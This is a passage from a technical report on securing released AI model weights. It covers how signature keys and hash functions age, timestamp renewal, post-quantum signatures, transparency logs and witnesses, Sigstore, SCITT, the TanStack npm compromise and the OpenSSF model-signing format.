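where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives about 2⁸² for an 896-bit number and 2¹¹⁷ for a 2048-bit one, a size in common use. The formula leaves out many practical costs, but it fits the recent records fairly well. It predicts that RSA-896 needs about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists their costs as 30 and 13.5 GPU-years, a ratio of 2.2.

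| Size of number | Work compared with RSA-896 | First publicly known factoring of a challenge number this size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | about 1/250,000 | August 1999 |
| 862 bits | about 0.4 | September 2026 (RSA-260) |
| 896 bits | 1 | September 2026 (RSA-896) |
| 1024 bits | about 30 | none |
| 2048 bits | about 35 billion | none |

On these figures, factoring a 2048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Cook's *New RSA number factored* uses a slightly different formula and finds that a 2048-bit key needs about ten billion times the effort of RSA-260. The estimates differ severalfold, but both are so large that the difference doesn't matter in practice. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) also puts 2048-bit keys beyond the reach of classical computers.

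Factoring a 1024-bit key takes thirty times the work of factoring RSA-896, or about 900 GPU-years, which a large AI company or a government could supply. But a forger may not even have to factor the key. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a method that forges signatures without factoring and cuts the computing needed by orders of magnitude. Kovacs's November report on forgery with less computing still counted keys of 2048 bits or more as secure.

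### Weak keys that stay in use

Publishers and authorities often keep using a key size long after researchers have shown that it is weak. Cavallar (2000) describes how researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number on 22 August 1999. Twelve years later, Fox-IT's *RSA-512 Certificates abused in the wild* (2011) traced malware to nine certificates with 512-bit keys, at least four of which belonged to ordinary HTTPS websites. Fox-IT concluded that the attacker had factored the keys, so guarding them, however well, would not have stopped the attacker from signing malware in the owners' names.

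Cosmic (2026) reported that a security researcher had factored 512-bit keys belonging to a certificate authority from the 1990s. Anyone who has the factors can issue certificates in the authority's name. New certificates pose almost no practical danger, because the authority's roots expired in October 2003. Accepting one would require a browser as old as Netscape 4.51 and a computer clock set back more than twenty years. The weakness is more serious for old signed documents, because a verifier who accepts a signature's claimed date is in effect setting the clock back to that date.

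*Broken By Design* (Feng, 2026) found that Alipay, a payment service with more than a billion users, was still using an app-signing certificate from 2009 with a 1024-bit key. Alipay's owner, Ant Group, classified Feng's findings as normal functionality.

### HAWK and the December warning

Newer signature schemes can also fail suddenly, through a mathematical discovery. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for NIST standardisation, that it had found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The main step in attacking HAWK is to search a high-dimensional grid of points, called a lattice, in blocks, and the computation required rises steeply with block size. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halved the block size needed to recover an equivalent secret key. They withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

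Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not endanger any signatures in use. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that the scheme can still be used securely, but only in a form too inefficient to compete. He also says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. HAWK's security margin was therefore thin before the AI model found the last step, and its failure is weak evidence against more conservative schemes.

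On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, but it did not name the algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they were withholding the methods.

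Cryptographers disagree about which algorithms are affected. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA's advice to look out for several kinds of signature, including most elliptic-curve signatures but not those on the larger curves P-384 and P-521. Elliptic-curve schemes rest on a different mathematical problem from RSA and use much shorter keys. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the same list would probably have appeared even without a new attack.

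Hurst's objection is a good one, and neither the public wording nor other reactions settle the question. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who advised people after receiving a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Whichever reading is right, a 256-bit curve would be a poor choice for someone signing model weights now if the signature has to last.

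### How hash functions age

A hash function tends to lose its properties one at a time, starting with collision resistance. Ronald Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. Researchers found weaknesses in 1993 and the first collisions in 2004, and by 2008 an ordinary computer could produce a collision in seconds.

Sotirov, Stevens and their colleagues used that weakness in 2008 to forge a certificate that all common browsers accepted. They collected about 30,000 website certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted, and found that about 9,000 used MD5. One company, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of those. The forgery took four steps.

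1. The team worked out what RapidSSL would put in its next certificate. Its automated system issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the final button, so the validity dates were easy to predict. The serial number took more effort.
2. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest. One was for an ordinary website. The other had the flag that allows its holder to issue certificates. They hid the bits that made the digests match inside the website's public key.
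3. They bought the ordinary certificate, and RapidSSL signed it.
4. They copied RapidSSL's signature onto the other certificate. It was valid there too, because a signature covers only the digest.

The team never attacked RapidSSL's RSA key. They had to know the whole certificate in advance, so random serial numbers would have stopped them. In 2012 researchers discovered that the makers of the Flame spyware had used a similar MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate and pass off their malware as a Windows update.

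Both forgeries required the attacker to prepare two inputs together. Nobody has a practical way to find a second file that matches the MD5 digest of an existing honest file. An MD5 digest from 1995 can therefore still identify an honest publisher's file today, if the verifier can be sure of the digest's date. It is also good evidence of the file's identity when the publisher is dishonest, because the publisher could not have planned a collision nine years before anyone knew how to make one. An MD5 digest that a dishonest publisher releases today is not good evidence, because the publisher could have prepared a collision. Feng produced an MD5 collision in nine seconds, but this alone would not let a stranger match Alipay's existing certificate, whose 1024-bit key is the more serious weakness.

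Quantum computers would weaken signatures more than hashes. A large enough machine running Shor's algorithm could work out the private key from an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. No existing machine is nearly large enough, but *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) would be enough to break a 2048-bit RSA key.

Grover's search, the best general quantum method for finding SHA-256 preimages, needs about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. The steps have to run one after another, and dividing the search among *k* machines makes it only √*k* times faster. A billion quantum computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need more than 10¹⁷ years. A quantum method for finding collisions needs only about 2⁸⁵ steps in theory, but it is no more realistic because it also needs a comparable number of stored values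 that the quantum computer can search.

The path from a file to a Bitcoin block header uses only SHA-256, so a break in Bitcoin's 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures would not let anyone change the digests under old blocks. It could let thieves spend other people's coins, because owners authorise payments with those signatures. A new mathematical attack on SHA-256 is still possible, and the discoveries of 2026 make it harder to predict when one might come.

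### One release from 2026 to 2036

Suppose Z.ai signs a release in June 2026 with an RSA key whose certificate expires in June 2029. Z.ai keeps the key after that, as many companies do, and a thief steals it in March 2031. In 2036, researchers publish a way to forge any RSA signature with little computing power.

| Date of check | Signature and certificate alone | With an independent timestamp on the signature from June 2026 |
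|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The holder of Z.ai's key signed the files at some point before the check | The holder signed them by June 2026 |
| 2030, after expiry | A strict verifier rejects the files; a lenient one relies on a date that the signer supplied | The holder signed them while the certificate was valid |
| 2032, after the theft | Either Z.ai or the thief could have signed them | The signature is almost five years older than the theft, so the thief did not make it |
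| 2037, after the break | Anyone could have signed them | The 2026 conclusion survives if the timestamp does |

In 2032 a verifier might find two sets of weights, one from Z.ai and one from the thief, both with claimed signing dates in June 2026. Without a timestamp, the verifier cannot tell from the signatures which set is genuine. A company that checked the release in 2027 and kept its own record of the digest can still recognise the right files, but it cannot easily convince anyone else.

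The break in 2036 is worse than the theft because it affects every RSA key, including those of certificate authorities. A forger can then create a false certificate for Z.ai as well as a false signature. The evidence saved in 2026 should therefore include the certificates and a signed statement from the authority that it had not revoked them, all under the same timestamp.

The last cell of the table depends on the kind of timestamp. A Bitcoin anchor can still prove the date in 2037 as long as SHA-256 remains secure. An RFC 3161 token signed with RSA has the same weakness as the release signature, because anyone who can break RSA could forge a token dated June 2026.

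The timeline also assumes that everyone learns of the theft and the break when they happen, but attackers may keep both secret. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported have always existed, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone else found them earlier. A careful verifier would therefore place the cut-off well before the public announcement. An older timestamp lets the verifier choose an earlier cut-off and still accept the signature.

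### Renewing the evidence

Someone who has only an RSA token can keep it useful by renewing it before RSA fails. RFC 4998, an internet standard published in 2007, describes how. For example, an archive that holds Z.ai's 2026 token could send the token's digest in 2034 to an authority that uses a newer signature algorithm, and receive a second token.

A verifier in 2037 works backwards from the second token. That token is valid, so the first one existed in 2034. Nobody could forge RSA tokens in 2034, so the first token is genuine, and Z.ai's signature existed in June 2026. Nobody had stolen the key by then, so its rightful holder made the signature. Each step depends on the archive having renewed the evidence before the old method failed. If the archive had waited until 2037, the second token would prove only that an RSA token existed in 2037, when anyone could have forged one.

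This kind of renewal doesn't require the original files, because the signature algorithm is the only thing that is failing. If the hash function is failing, the archive has to return to the files and hash them again with a new function, H′:

```
h = H′(file)
a = H′(all earlier timestamps for that file)
the new timestamp covers H′(h ‖ a)
```

Including both *h* and *a* ties the old timestamps to the file itself. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta made this correction to the earlier proposal. Reading a model the size of Kimi K3 at 500 megabytes a second would take about 52 minutes, so the computation takes little time. RFC 4998 uses Merkle trees so that one new timestamp can cover a whole archive.

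The archive also has to renew its timestamp tokens on a schedule, because the timestamping authorities' certificates expire. It may need to do this several times before any algorithm fails. A Bitcoin anchor has no certificate, so it needs renewal only when SHA-256 weakens.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Renewal protects old signatures, and new ones can use post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist both conventional and quantum attacks. NIST has standardised ML-DSA, which relies on lattice problems, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

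ML-DSA, like HAWK, is based on lattices, and a separate set of results from Anthropic in November 2026 raised doubts about lattice-based cryptography. The results included a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, with a running time that grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new method needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks at the sizes NIST has standardised. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise says that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

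CIRG recommends continuing the move, choosing the highest security level that each use can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. For example, Z.ai could sign a release with both RSA and ML-DSA. A forger would then have to break both schemes if verifiers require both signatures, but only the weaker one if verifiers accept either.

The size of post-quantum signatures, a common objection to them, hardly matters for model weights. A 2048-bit RSA signature takes 256 bytes, an ML-DSA signature between about 2,400 and 4,600, and an SLH-DSA signature between about 8,000 and 50,000. All are negligible next to a 1.56-terabyte download. Signing with SLH-DSA is slow, which matters little for a developer that releases a few models a year but more for an audit log with thousands of entries a second, unless the operator signs them in batches.

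Every key in Z.ai's certificate chain would have to change, from its own up to the root, and so would the list of roots in the verifier's software. If Z.ai changed its key but an authority still signed its certificate with RSA, a forger who broke RSA could issue a certificate in Z.ai's name for the forger's own post-quantum key. The NSA warns that keys built into hardware are especially hard to change, since owners may be unable to update them after purchase. In 2025, Sigstore set out a plan to let people sign with post-quantum keys as soon as possible, and to convert its own certificate authority, log and timestamping service once well-tested software is available.

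## Systems that combine signatures with public logs

Several systems use both signatures and public ledgers, because a signature doesn't show that everyone received the same file, and a log entry doesn't by itself identify who vouches for the file.

### Two valid versions of one release

Suppose Z.ai signs two manifests, both labelled "GLM-5.2, version 1.0", and sends one listing clean weights to an evaluator and one listing altered weights to a single customer. Both signatures are valid, and Z.ai could get a valid timestamp for each. This is equivocation by the signer rather than by a log operator.

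A log helps if the customer's software rejects any manifest without an inclusion proof. Z.ai then has to log both manifests, and anyone who searches the log for GLM-5.2 will find two entries for version 1.0. Z.ai needs the log operator's help to hide one of them. Suppose the log already holds three entries with digests *a*, *b* and *c*, and *p* = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*). The operator makes two copies of the tree and puts the clean manifest's digest, *x*, fourth in one and the altered manifest's digest, *y*, fourth in the other.

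```
root shown to the evaluator:   H(1 ‖ p ‖ H(1 ‖ c ‖ x))
root shown to the customer:    H(1 ‖ p ‖ H(1 ‖ c ‖ y))
```

The operator signs both roots, and each recipient's inclusion proof works. But if the recipients ever compare roots, they will have proof that the operator cheated, because an honest log has only one fourth entry. The operator can't repair the split later, because any tree with *y* in fourth place will fail to match the root that the evaluator kept. The operator therefore has to prevent the recipients from ever comparing roots.

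### Consistency proofs and monitors

A consistency proof is a short list of digests that lets someone check that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged. Growth from four entries to seven needs only one digest, but other sizes need more. Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. The operator sends *p*, *c*, *d* and *s*, where *d* is the digest of the fourth entry and *s* covers the last three. The checker then computes both roots:

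```
old root = H(1 ‖ p ‖ c)
new root = H(1 ‖ H(1 ‖ p ‖ H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)) ‖ s)
```

If both results match the roots the operator signed, the first three entries are the same in each tree. Even for a log of a billion entries, the proof takes at most 31 digests, which is less than a kilobyte.

A consistency proof doesn't show whether a log's entries are legitimate, so someone has to read them. In Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues designed for website certificates, monitors regularly download new entries and look for suspicious ones. Certificate authorities submit each new certificate to a log, which keeps out spam by accepting only certificates that lead to a root on its list. The log returns a signed timestamp, and a browser can refuse any certificate that lacks one. If the log can't produce the entry that matches a signed timestamp, the timestamp is evidence against the log's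 operator.

If browsers had required certificates to be publicly logged in 2011, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to log the false google.com certificate or have browsers reject it. Google could then have found it the next time it checked the log, instead of seven weeks later.

### Witnesses

Monitors can catch a split view only if they compare roots with each other. Witnesses make that comparison routine. Each witness stores the last root it countersigned for a log. It does not countersign a new root without a valid consistency proof, or a different root for the same number of entries. The customer's software accepts only roots with enough countersignatures.

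transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single witness can establish that a log is append-only, but that ruling out a split view takes a quorum of *N* out of *M* witnesses. The right quorum follows from counting. Any two groups of *N* witnesses have at least 2*N* − *M* members in common, and an honest witness won't sign two conflicting roots. A split view therefore needs at least 2*N* − *M* dishonest witnesses. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, that means five. With a quorum of eight, one is enough. With a quorum of seven, the operator needs none, because it can show each history to a different group of honest witnesses. A high quorum is more fragile, though: if six of the 15 go offline, nobody can reach a quorum of 10.

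Witnesses don't check what the entries contain. They would countersign a log with two entries for GLM-5.2 version 1.0 as long as everyone saw both, so monitors have to notice that there are two.

Witnessing is still at an early stage. An informal network called OmniWitness covered several logs, including Sigstore's, but had trouble keeping its participants' software and lists of logs up to date. Its successor uses 15 dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitness, which trusted custodians keep around the world. One team at Google operates all of them, so transparency.dev considers only one reputation to be at stake and wants more independent operators.

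Other witnesses are mostly for testing. Google runs development and staging witnesses and is still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, a staging witness and a production witness with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service is likely to have bugs and that nobody is paged when it fails. For now, anyone relying on a transparency log usually has to trust the operator and hope that the log's monitors compare what the log has shown them.

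### Signing with Sigstore

Sigstore combines short-lived certificates with two public logs, one for certificates and one for signatures. Z.ai could use it to sign GLM-5.2 as follows.

1. *Login.* An employee logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider returns an identity token, a signed message that names the account. An automated release pipeline can also get a token, which names the pipeline.
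2. *Keys.* The employee's software creates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. *Certificate.* Fulcio checks the token, records the coming certificate in a public log, and issues it. The certificate binds the key to the account and, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, is valid for ten minutes.
4. *Signature.* The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
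5. *Log entry.* It sends the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, which returns proof of the entry.
6. *Timestamp.* A timestamp authority signs the time together with a digest of the signature.
7. *Bundle.* The software saves the signature, certificate, log proof and timestamp in a small file that Z.ai publishes with the weights.

A company that downloads the weights checks the signature, the path from the certificate to Fulcio's root, and the account named in the certificate. It also checks that the timestamp falls within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime and that the log entry refers to this signature. GitHub's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026) describes a flaw in how Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, performed this last check. A specially made bundle could pass even though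 its log entry was unrelated to the file. An attacker with a stolen account could have used the flaw to sign files without leaving an entry for the owner to find. Newer versions fix the problem.

If every check passes, the company knows that someone logged in to that account at that time and signed the manifest. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that this doesn't show whether the person should have had access to the account, or whether the software is any good. Fulcio checks only that the signer controls the login, not company records, so a stranger can get an equally valid signature under a similar-looking account. The company therefore has to know beforehand which account Z.ai uses.

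The bundle also doesn't show where the company got the file. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, points out that a package uploaded to two registries has the same Sigstore signature in both. This matters when a build system searches a private registry and a public one for the same package name and takes the package from the wrong one. McCann proposes that each registry add its own signature, so the user can reject a package from the wrong source.

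An intruder at Fulcio could issue a certificate in anyone's name, as DigiNotar's intruder did. The difference is that Sigstore's verifiers reject certificates that are missing from the public log, so the real owner has a chance to notice the false one. Sigstore could then withdraw trust in Fulcio's key through a separate set of root keys, which five people at different organisations keep offline. Three of them are needed to replace top-level keys.

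These systems depend on somebody reading the logs. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go unnoticed if no third party does. Purdue University checks that Rekor only grows, but each signer has to watch for misuse of its own name, which has proved difficult. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the company wanted to find any entry made under the release identity of AICR, one of its software projects, that did not come from a real release. The original Rekor cannot be searched by such an identity, so NVIDIA's software had to read every entry, and it read them about 50 times more slowly than the log grew. The redesigned log, Rekor v2, can be read about a hundred times faster, which is just enough to keep up.

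### Order in a log and date

Fulcio certificates expire so quickly that almost everyone who checks a signature does so after expiry, so they need a trustworthy time of signing. Without one, a signer who secretly kept the private key, or a thief who copied it, could keep using it for years.

According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the original Rekor takes the time from its own internal clock and doesn't include it in the data that goes into the Merkle tree. The operator can therefore change the time without changing the root, so no consistency proof will expose the change. An intruder on the Rekor server could make a signature from outside the ten-minute window look valid.

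Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the new log no longer returns signed timestamps. The signer's software instead gets an RFC 3161 token from a separate timestamp authority. A dishonest log operator now also needs a dishonest timestamp authority to pass off a late signature as an early one. The token is now essential, and NVIDIA's software will not sign to Rekor v2 unless a timestamp authority is available.

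A log can prove that entry 500 was added before entry 501, but not when either was added, because the digests would be the same if the operator had built the whole tree in one afternoon. An outside timestamp on the root sets a latest possible date for the entries. If an authority stamps the root of a 501-entry log on 1 June, all 501 entries existed by then. The log also shows only the order in which statements were logged, which may differ from the order in which they were signed, since someone may sign a statement in March and log it in May.

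Most signers still use the original Rekor log unless they choose Rekor v2. Sigstore planned to make v2 the default but later decided to keep the original for the foreseeable future. Rekor v2 breaks compatibility with some existing software, and the move to post-quantum signatures will do so again. Sigstore hopes to limit the disruption. Signers who stay with the original log can still add a token from a timestamp authority.

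Rekor v2 should eventually have witnesses too. Sigstore promised them "soon" at launch, and its *Releases* lists log witnessing among the changes in a November 2025 version, but software support doesn't mean that independent witnesses now countersign the public log.

### SCITT: one framework for many kinds of statement

Sigstore's logs hold certificates and signatures, mostly for software. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). SCITT covers signed statements of any kind about a product, including test reports. The IETF published the architecture as RFC 9943 in March 2026.

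To publish its assessment of GLM-5.2 this way, CAISI would sign a statement that contains the report's digest and names CAISI as the issuer and GLM-5.2 as the subject. It would then submit the statement to a transparency service, an organisation that runs a log. The service has to check the signature against its list of accepted trust anchors. It then applies its registration policy, the conditions that a statement must meet to enter the log. A policy could require every evaluation report to include the digest of the weights tested. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did not include this digest.

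If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. Anyone can check the receipt without contacting the service. CAISI could register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts, so readers who distrust one operator can rely on a receipt from another.

The registration policy makes the operator more accountable than the operator of a plain log. The service must put the policy and its list of trust anchors in the log, and must keep enough information for an auditor to repeat every admission check. An auditor could then prove that the service had admitted a statement against its own rules.

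If Z.ai and CAISI use the same subject identifier for GLM-5.2, a reader can find the release, the assessment and any later corrections together. The record may still be incomplete because, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, issuers can register some statements and hold back others. They advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service the reader trusts. This stops an issuer from making a claim privately to one customer, but it doesn't force a tester to publish a bad result. Registration also proves only that the issuer made a statement, not that the statement is true.

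The SCITT standard requires every service to avoid equivocation but leaves the method to each log's design, so the reliability of a SCITT receipt depends on the monitoring or witnessing behind it. The standard also allows a service whose signing key was stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This is a sensible way to recover, but honest issuers who registered after that point may have to register again, and readers have to accept an exception to the rule that the log only grows.

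Public log entries can also reveal too much. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) notes that attackers have used Certificate Transparency logs to discover new domains and target them. A log entry for an unreleased model could reveal to competitors that the model exists. SCITT lets an issuer sign a digest in place of the full document, which hides the contents but not the issuer's name.

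### Who signed a blockchain entry

Blockchains already combine a ledger with signatures. An ordinary Bitcoin or Ethereum transaction carries a signature from the account that pays for it, which participants check before accepting the transaction. An entry on Ethereum proves that the holder of a certain key sent it, but it doesn't prove who that holder is, because anyone can create an account in seconds without giving a name. With OpenTimestamps, the calendar server signs the transaction rather than the person who submitted the hash.

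Z.ai could connect an account to its name by publishing two statements. It would sign one with the key in its certificate, declaring that the account belongs to Z.ai, and send the other from the account, naming Z.ai and the certificate. It needs both because Z.ai could use the first alone to claim a stranger's account and everything the stranger had anchored, and a stranger could use the second alone to claim to be Z.ai.

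The verifier still gets the name from a certificate authority. Z.ai could post the account's address on its website instead, but the verifier would then depend on the website's certificate. A permissioned ledger needs an organisation to check who its members are, which is the same job a certificate authority does.

Z.ai would also need a way to disown the account if someone stole its key. Public blockchains have no standard equivalent of a revocation list, and the thief's transactions would look exactly like Z.ai's. Z.ai would have to announce the theft somewhere that verifiers check and state the date or block after which they should ignore the account. Verifiers could then use the ledger's fixed order to tell which entries came before that point.

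### Blockchains and transparency logs compared

| | Bitcoin | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier trusts | Most of the mining power, and the verifier's own copy of the chain | The operator, or a quorum of witnesses where they exist |
| Cost | A fee per transaction, which batching can spread over many files | Often free to the signer; the operator pays for the servers |
| Delay | Minutes to hours, plus about an hour for six blocks | A few seconds in Rekor v2 |
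| If the operator stops | No single operator; the chain lasts while people keep copies | Saved proofs still work; searching needs an archive |

The difference in trust between a transparency log and a public blockchain is greatest when the log's operator could gain by cheating. A developer that runs its own log could show one history to a regulator and another to the public, at least until someone compared them. This would be very hard on Bitcoin, where thousands of people already check the same chain. Independent witnesses reduce the difference, but few are in production yet.

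A transparency log is faster and cheaper than a blockchain, especially for anyone with many entries. Batching entries removes much of the cost difference, but each batch still has to wait for a block.

Operators often close logs, so a log's survival cannot be assumed. Certificate Transparency logs are usually divided into shards, each covering a fixed period. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the closure of one log's 2025 shards in January 2026. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) described a plan to copy a retiring shard to the Internet Archive before taking it offline. Rekor v2 also starts a new log every year and freezes the old one.

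A Sigstore bundle remains valid after its log closes, because the bundle contains the inclusion proof and the verifier needs only the log's public key. In 2036, a customer with a saved bundle could still show that Z.ai logged a particular manifest. Without an archive of the log, however, the customer couldn't search for other entries, such as a second "version 1.0" logged the same week. A blockchain is better in this respect, but only if Z.ai put something searchable on it. A batch root on Bitcoin reveals nothing about the files it covers, so the blockchain alone wouldn't expose a second version either.

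Blockchains and transparency logs can also be used together. The project *rekor-evm* records Rekor's signed roots on networks built on top of Ethereum, so that the blockchain acts as a witness. A verifier who trusts a recent Ethereum checkpoint can confirm that an entry is in Rekor even if Rekor's operator is dishonest or has lost control of its key. The blockchain stores only occasional roots, which keeps costs down, while the transparency log holds the entries and the Fulcio certificates identify the signers.

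### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, an attacker used this sort of system to publish malicious versions of TanStack packages with valid credentials. TanStack makes popular JavaScript libraries and distributes them through npm, the main JavaScript package registry. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reported that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. According to GitLab, the malware steals credentials, and each package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart.

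The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI developer Mistral. Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, was among the companies hit on the first day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

The attacker had run code inside TanStack's release pipeline and used the pipeline's login to get certificates from Fulcio. Each malicious package therefore came with a valid attestation, a signed statement of how the package was built. SLSA, a project that defines security levels for building software, found that these attestations accurately named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service. Nobody could tell them apart from the attestations on genuine packages.

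A user who checked one of these packages would have correctly concluded that the files had not changed since signing and came from TanStack's pipeline, not from an impostor with a similar name. The user could also have confirmed that the signature was made while the certificate was valid and that everyone who downloaded that version got the same files. But those files contained malware that TanStack's developers had not written, in a release they had never approved. An attestation records which pipeline ran, not whether the pipeline did only what its owners intended.

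Short-lived keys didn't help, because the attacker could use the login to get a new one. A Bitcoin anchor would only have given the malware a reliable date. Even a rule that accepted packages only from TanStack's usual build service would have let the malicious packages through.

Checking the public record could have shortened the attack. NVIDIA plans to look for log entries that don't match any real release of its own software, and the same test would have been suitable here. SLSA points to a simpler clue, which is that the pipeline runs that published the malware all ended with the status "failure". An alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the problem within minutes. Both methods work only after the malware is public.

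### Build isolation and independent rebuilding

SLSA disputes reports that the malicious packages had met its Build Level 3. The attestations were cryptographically valid, but npm's built-in system meets only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated attestations. Level 2 is useful against impostors, because a stranger can't get an attestation that names TanStack's repository. At Level 3, the build service must also prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing the signing credentials. The TanStack attacker relied on the absence of both protections, so SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack.

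SLSA is defending its own standard, but its argument holds for the route this attacker took, though not for every attack on a pipeline. Level 3 doesn't cover whether the source code is safe or whether the pipeline's settings let outsiders in, and SLSA concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build service can still produce a correct-looking attestation. Isolation also shifts trust to whoever controls the shared workflow that developers have to use to reach Level 3 on GitHub.

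*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* proposes a different safeguard, in which the transparency service creates the signing keys so that the build system never holds them. This would protect against key theft, but it would probably not have stopped the TanStack attacker, who had the pipeline's login and could have presented it to the transparency service as well.

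Independent rebuilding checks a package without relying on the original pipeline. A rebuilder takes the published source code, builds the package on separate machines, and publishes the result. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives identical bytes, anyone can compare the digests of the two packages. TanStack's malicious versions would have failed this comparison, because the malware wasn't in the source code. The comparison can't catch malware in the source, since every rebuilder would reproduce it. For that risk, SLSA has separate attestations that record whether a change went through the required review and who took part.

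## Released model weights

A company that downloads GLM-5.2 has to check the files by comparing their digests with digests from a source it trusts. It can't check the model by rebuilding it, as people can with a software package, because that would mean repeating the training. OpenSSF's model-signing project has produced a standard format for publishing the digests of a model's files under one signature.

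### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A released model is a folder of files, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the usual ways of signing software work poorly for it. If Z.ai packed the folder into a single archive and signed that, correcting one line in a settings file would change the archive's digest, and every user would have to download and check the whole archive again. If Z.ai signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid.

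The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) instead uses one signature to cover a list of all the files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signer's software hashes each file and records its path and digest in a manifest, then wraps the manifest in three layers.

1. *Statement.* The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about software. The statement has room for other facts, such as the contents of the model card (the publisher's description of the model). The documentation of the signing library, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), leaves that use for the future.
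2. *Envelope.* The envelope holds the statement together with the signature on it, so that nobody has to keep track of two files.
3. *Bundle.* The bundle adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature.

Signing produces one small file, called `model.sig` by default, which the publisher puts beside the model. The signature is detached, meaning that signing doesn't change the model files, so programs that could already load them still can.

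OMS lets signers prove their identity in more than one way. The choice affects what the bundle contains and what a verifier must know in advance.

| Signing method | What the bundle adds | What the verifier must already know | Evidence of the signing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The public key | That the key belongs to Z.ai | None |
| Certificate | The certificate chain | Which root to trust and which name to expect | None |
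| Sigstore | A short-lived certificate and a log entry | Z.ai's account and its login provider | A time from the log or a timestamp authority |

If Z.ai signed with a bare key or an ordinary certificate, it would have to get an independent timestamp separately. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the library, recommends Sigstore as the default.

Signers also need to choose the key type carefully. The library's instructions for bare keys have the signer generate one on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that came under suspicion after the NSA's warning in December 2026. For keys kept in dedicated hardware, the library also accepts the larger curves P-384 and P-521, but no post-quantum algorithm.

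### A release with one changed byte

Suppose Z.ai releases a small model whose weights are split into two files, called shards. The release also has a configuration file, a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model reads, and a chat template, which arranges instructions and messages in the layout the model expects. The manifest might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

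```
config.json                         5b0e...
chat_template.jinja                 91c4...
tokenizer.json                      e27a...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    3fd8...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    a60b...
```
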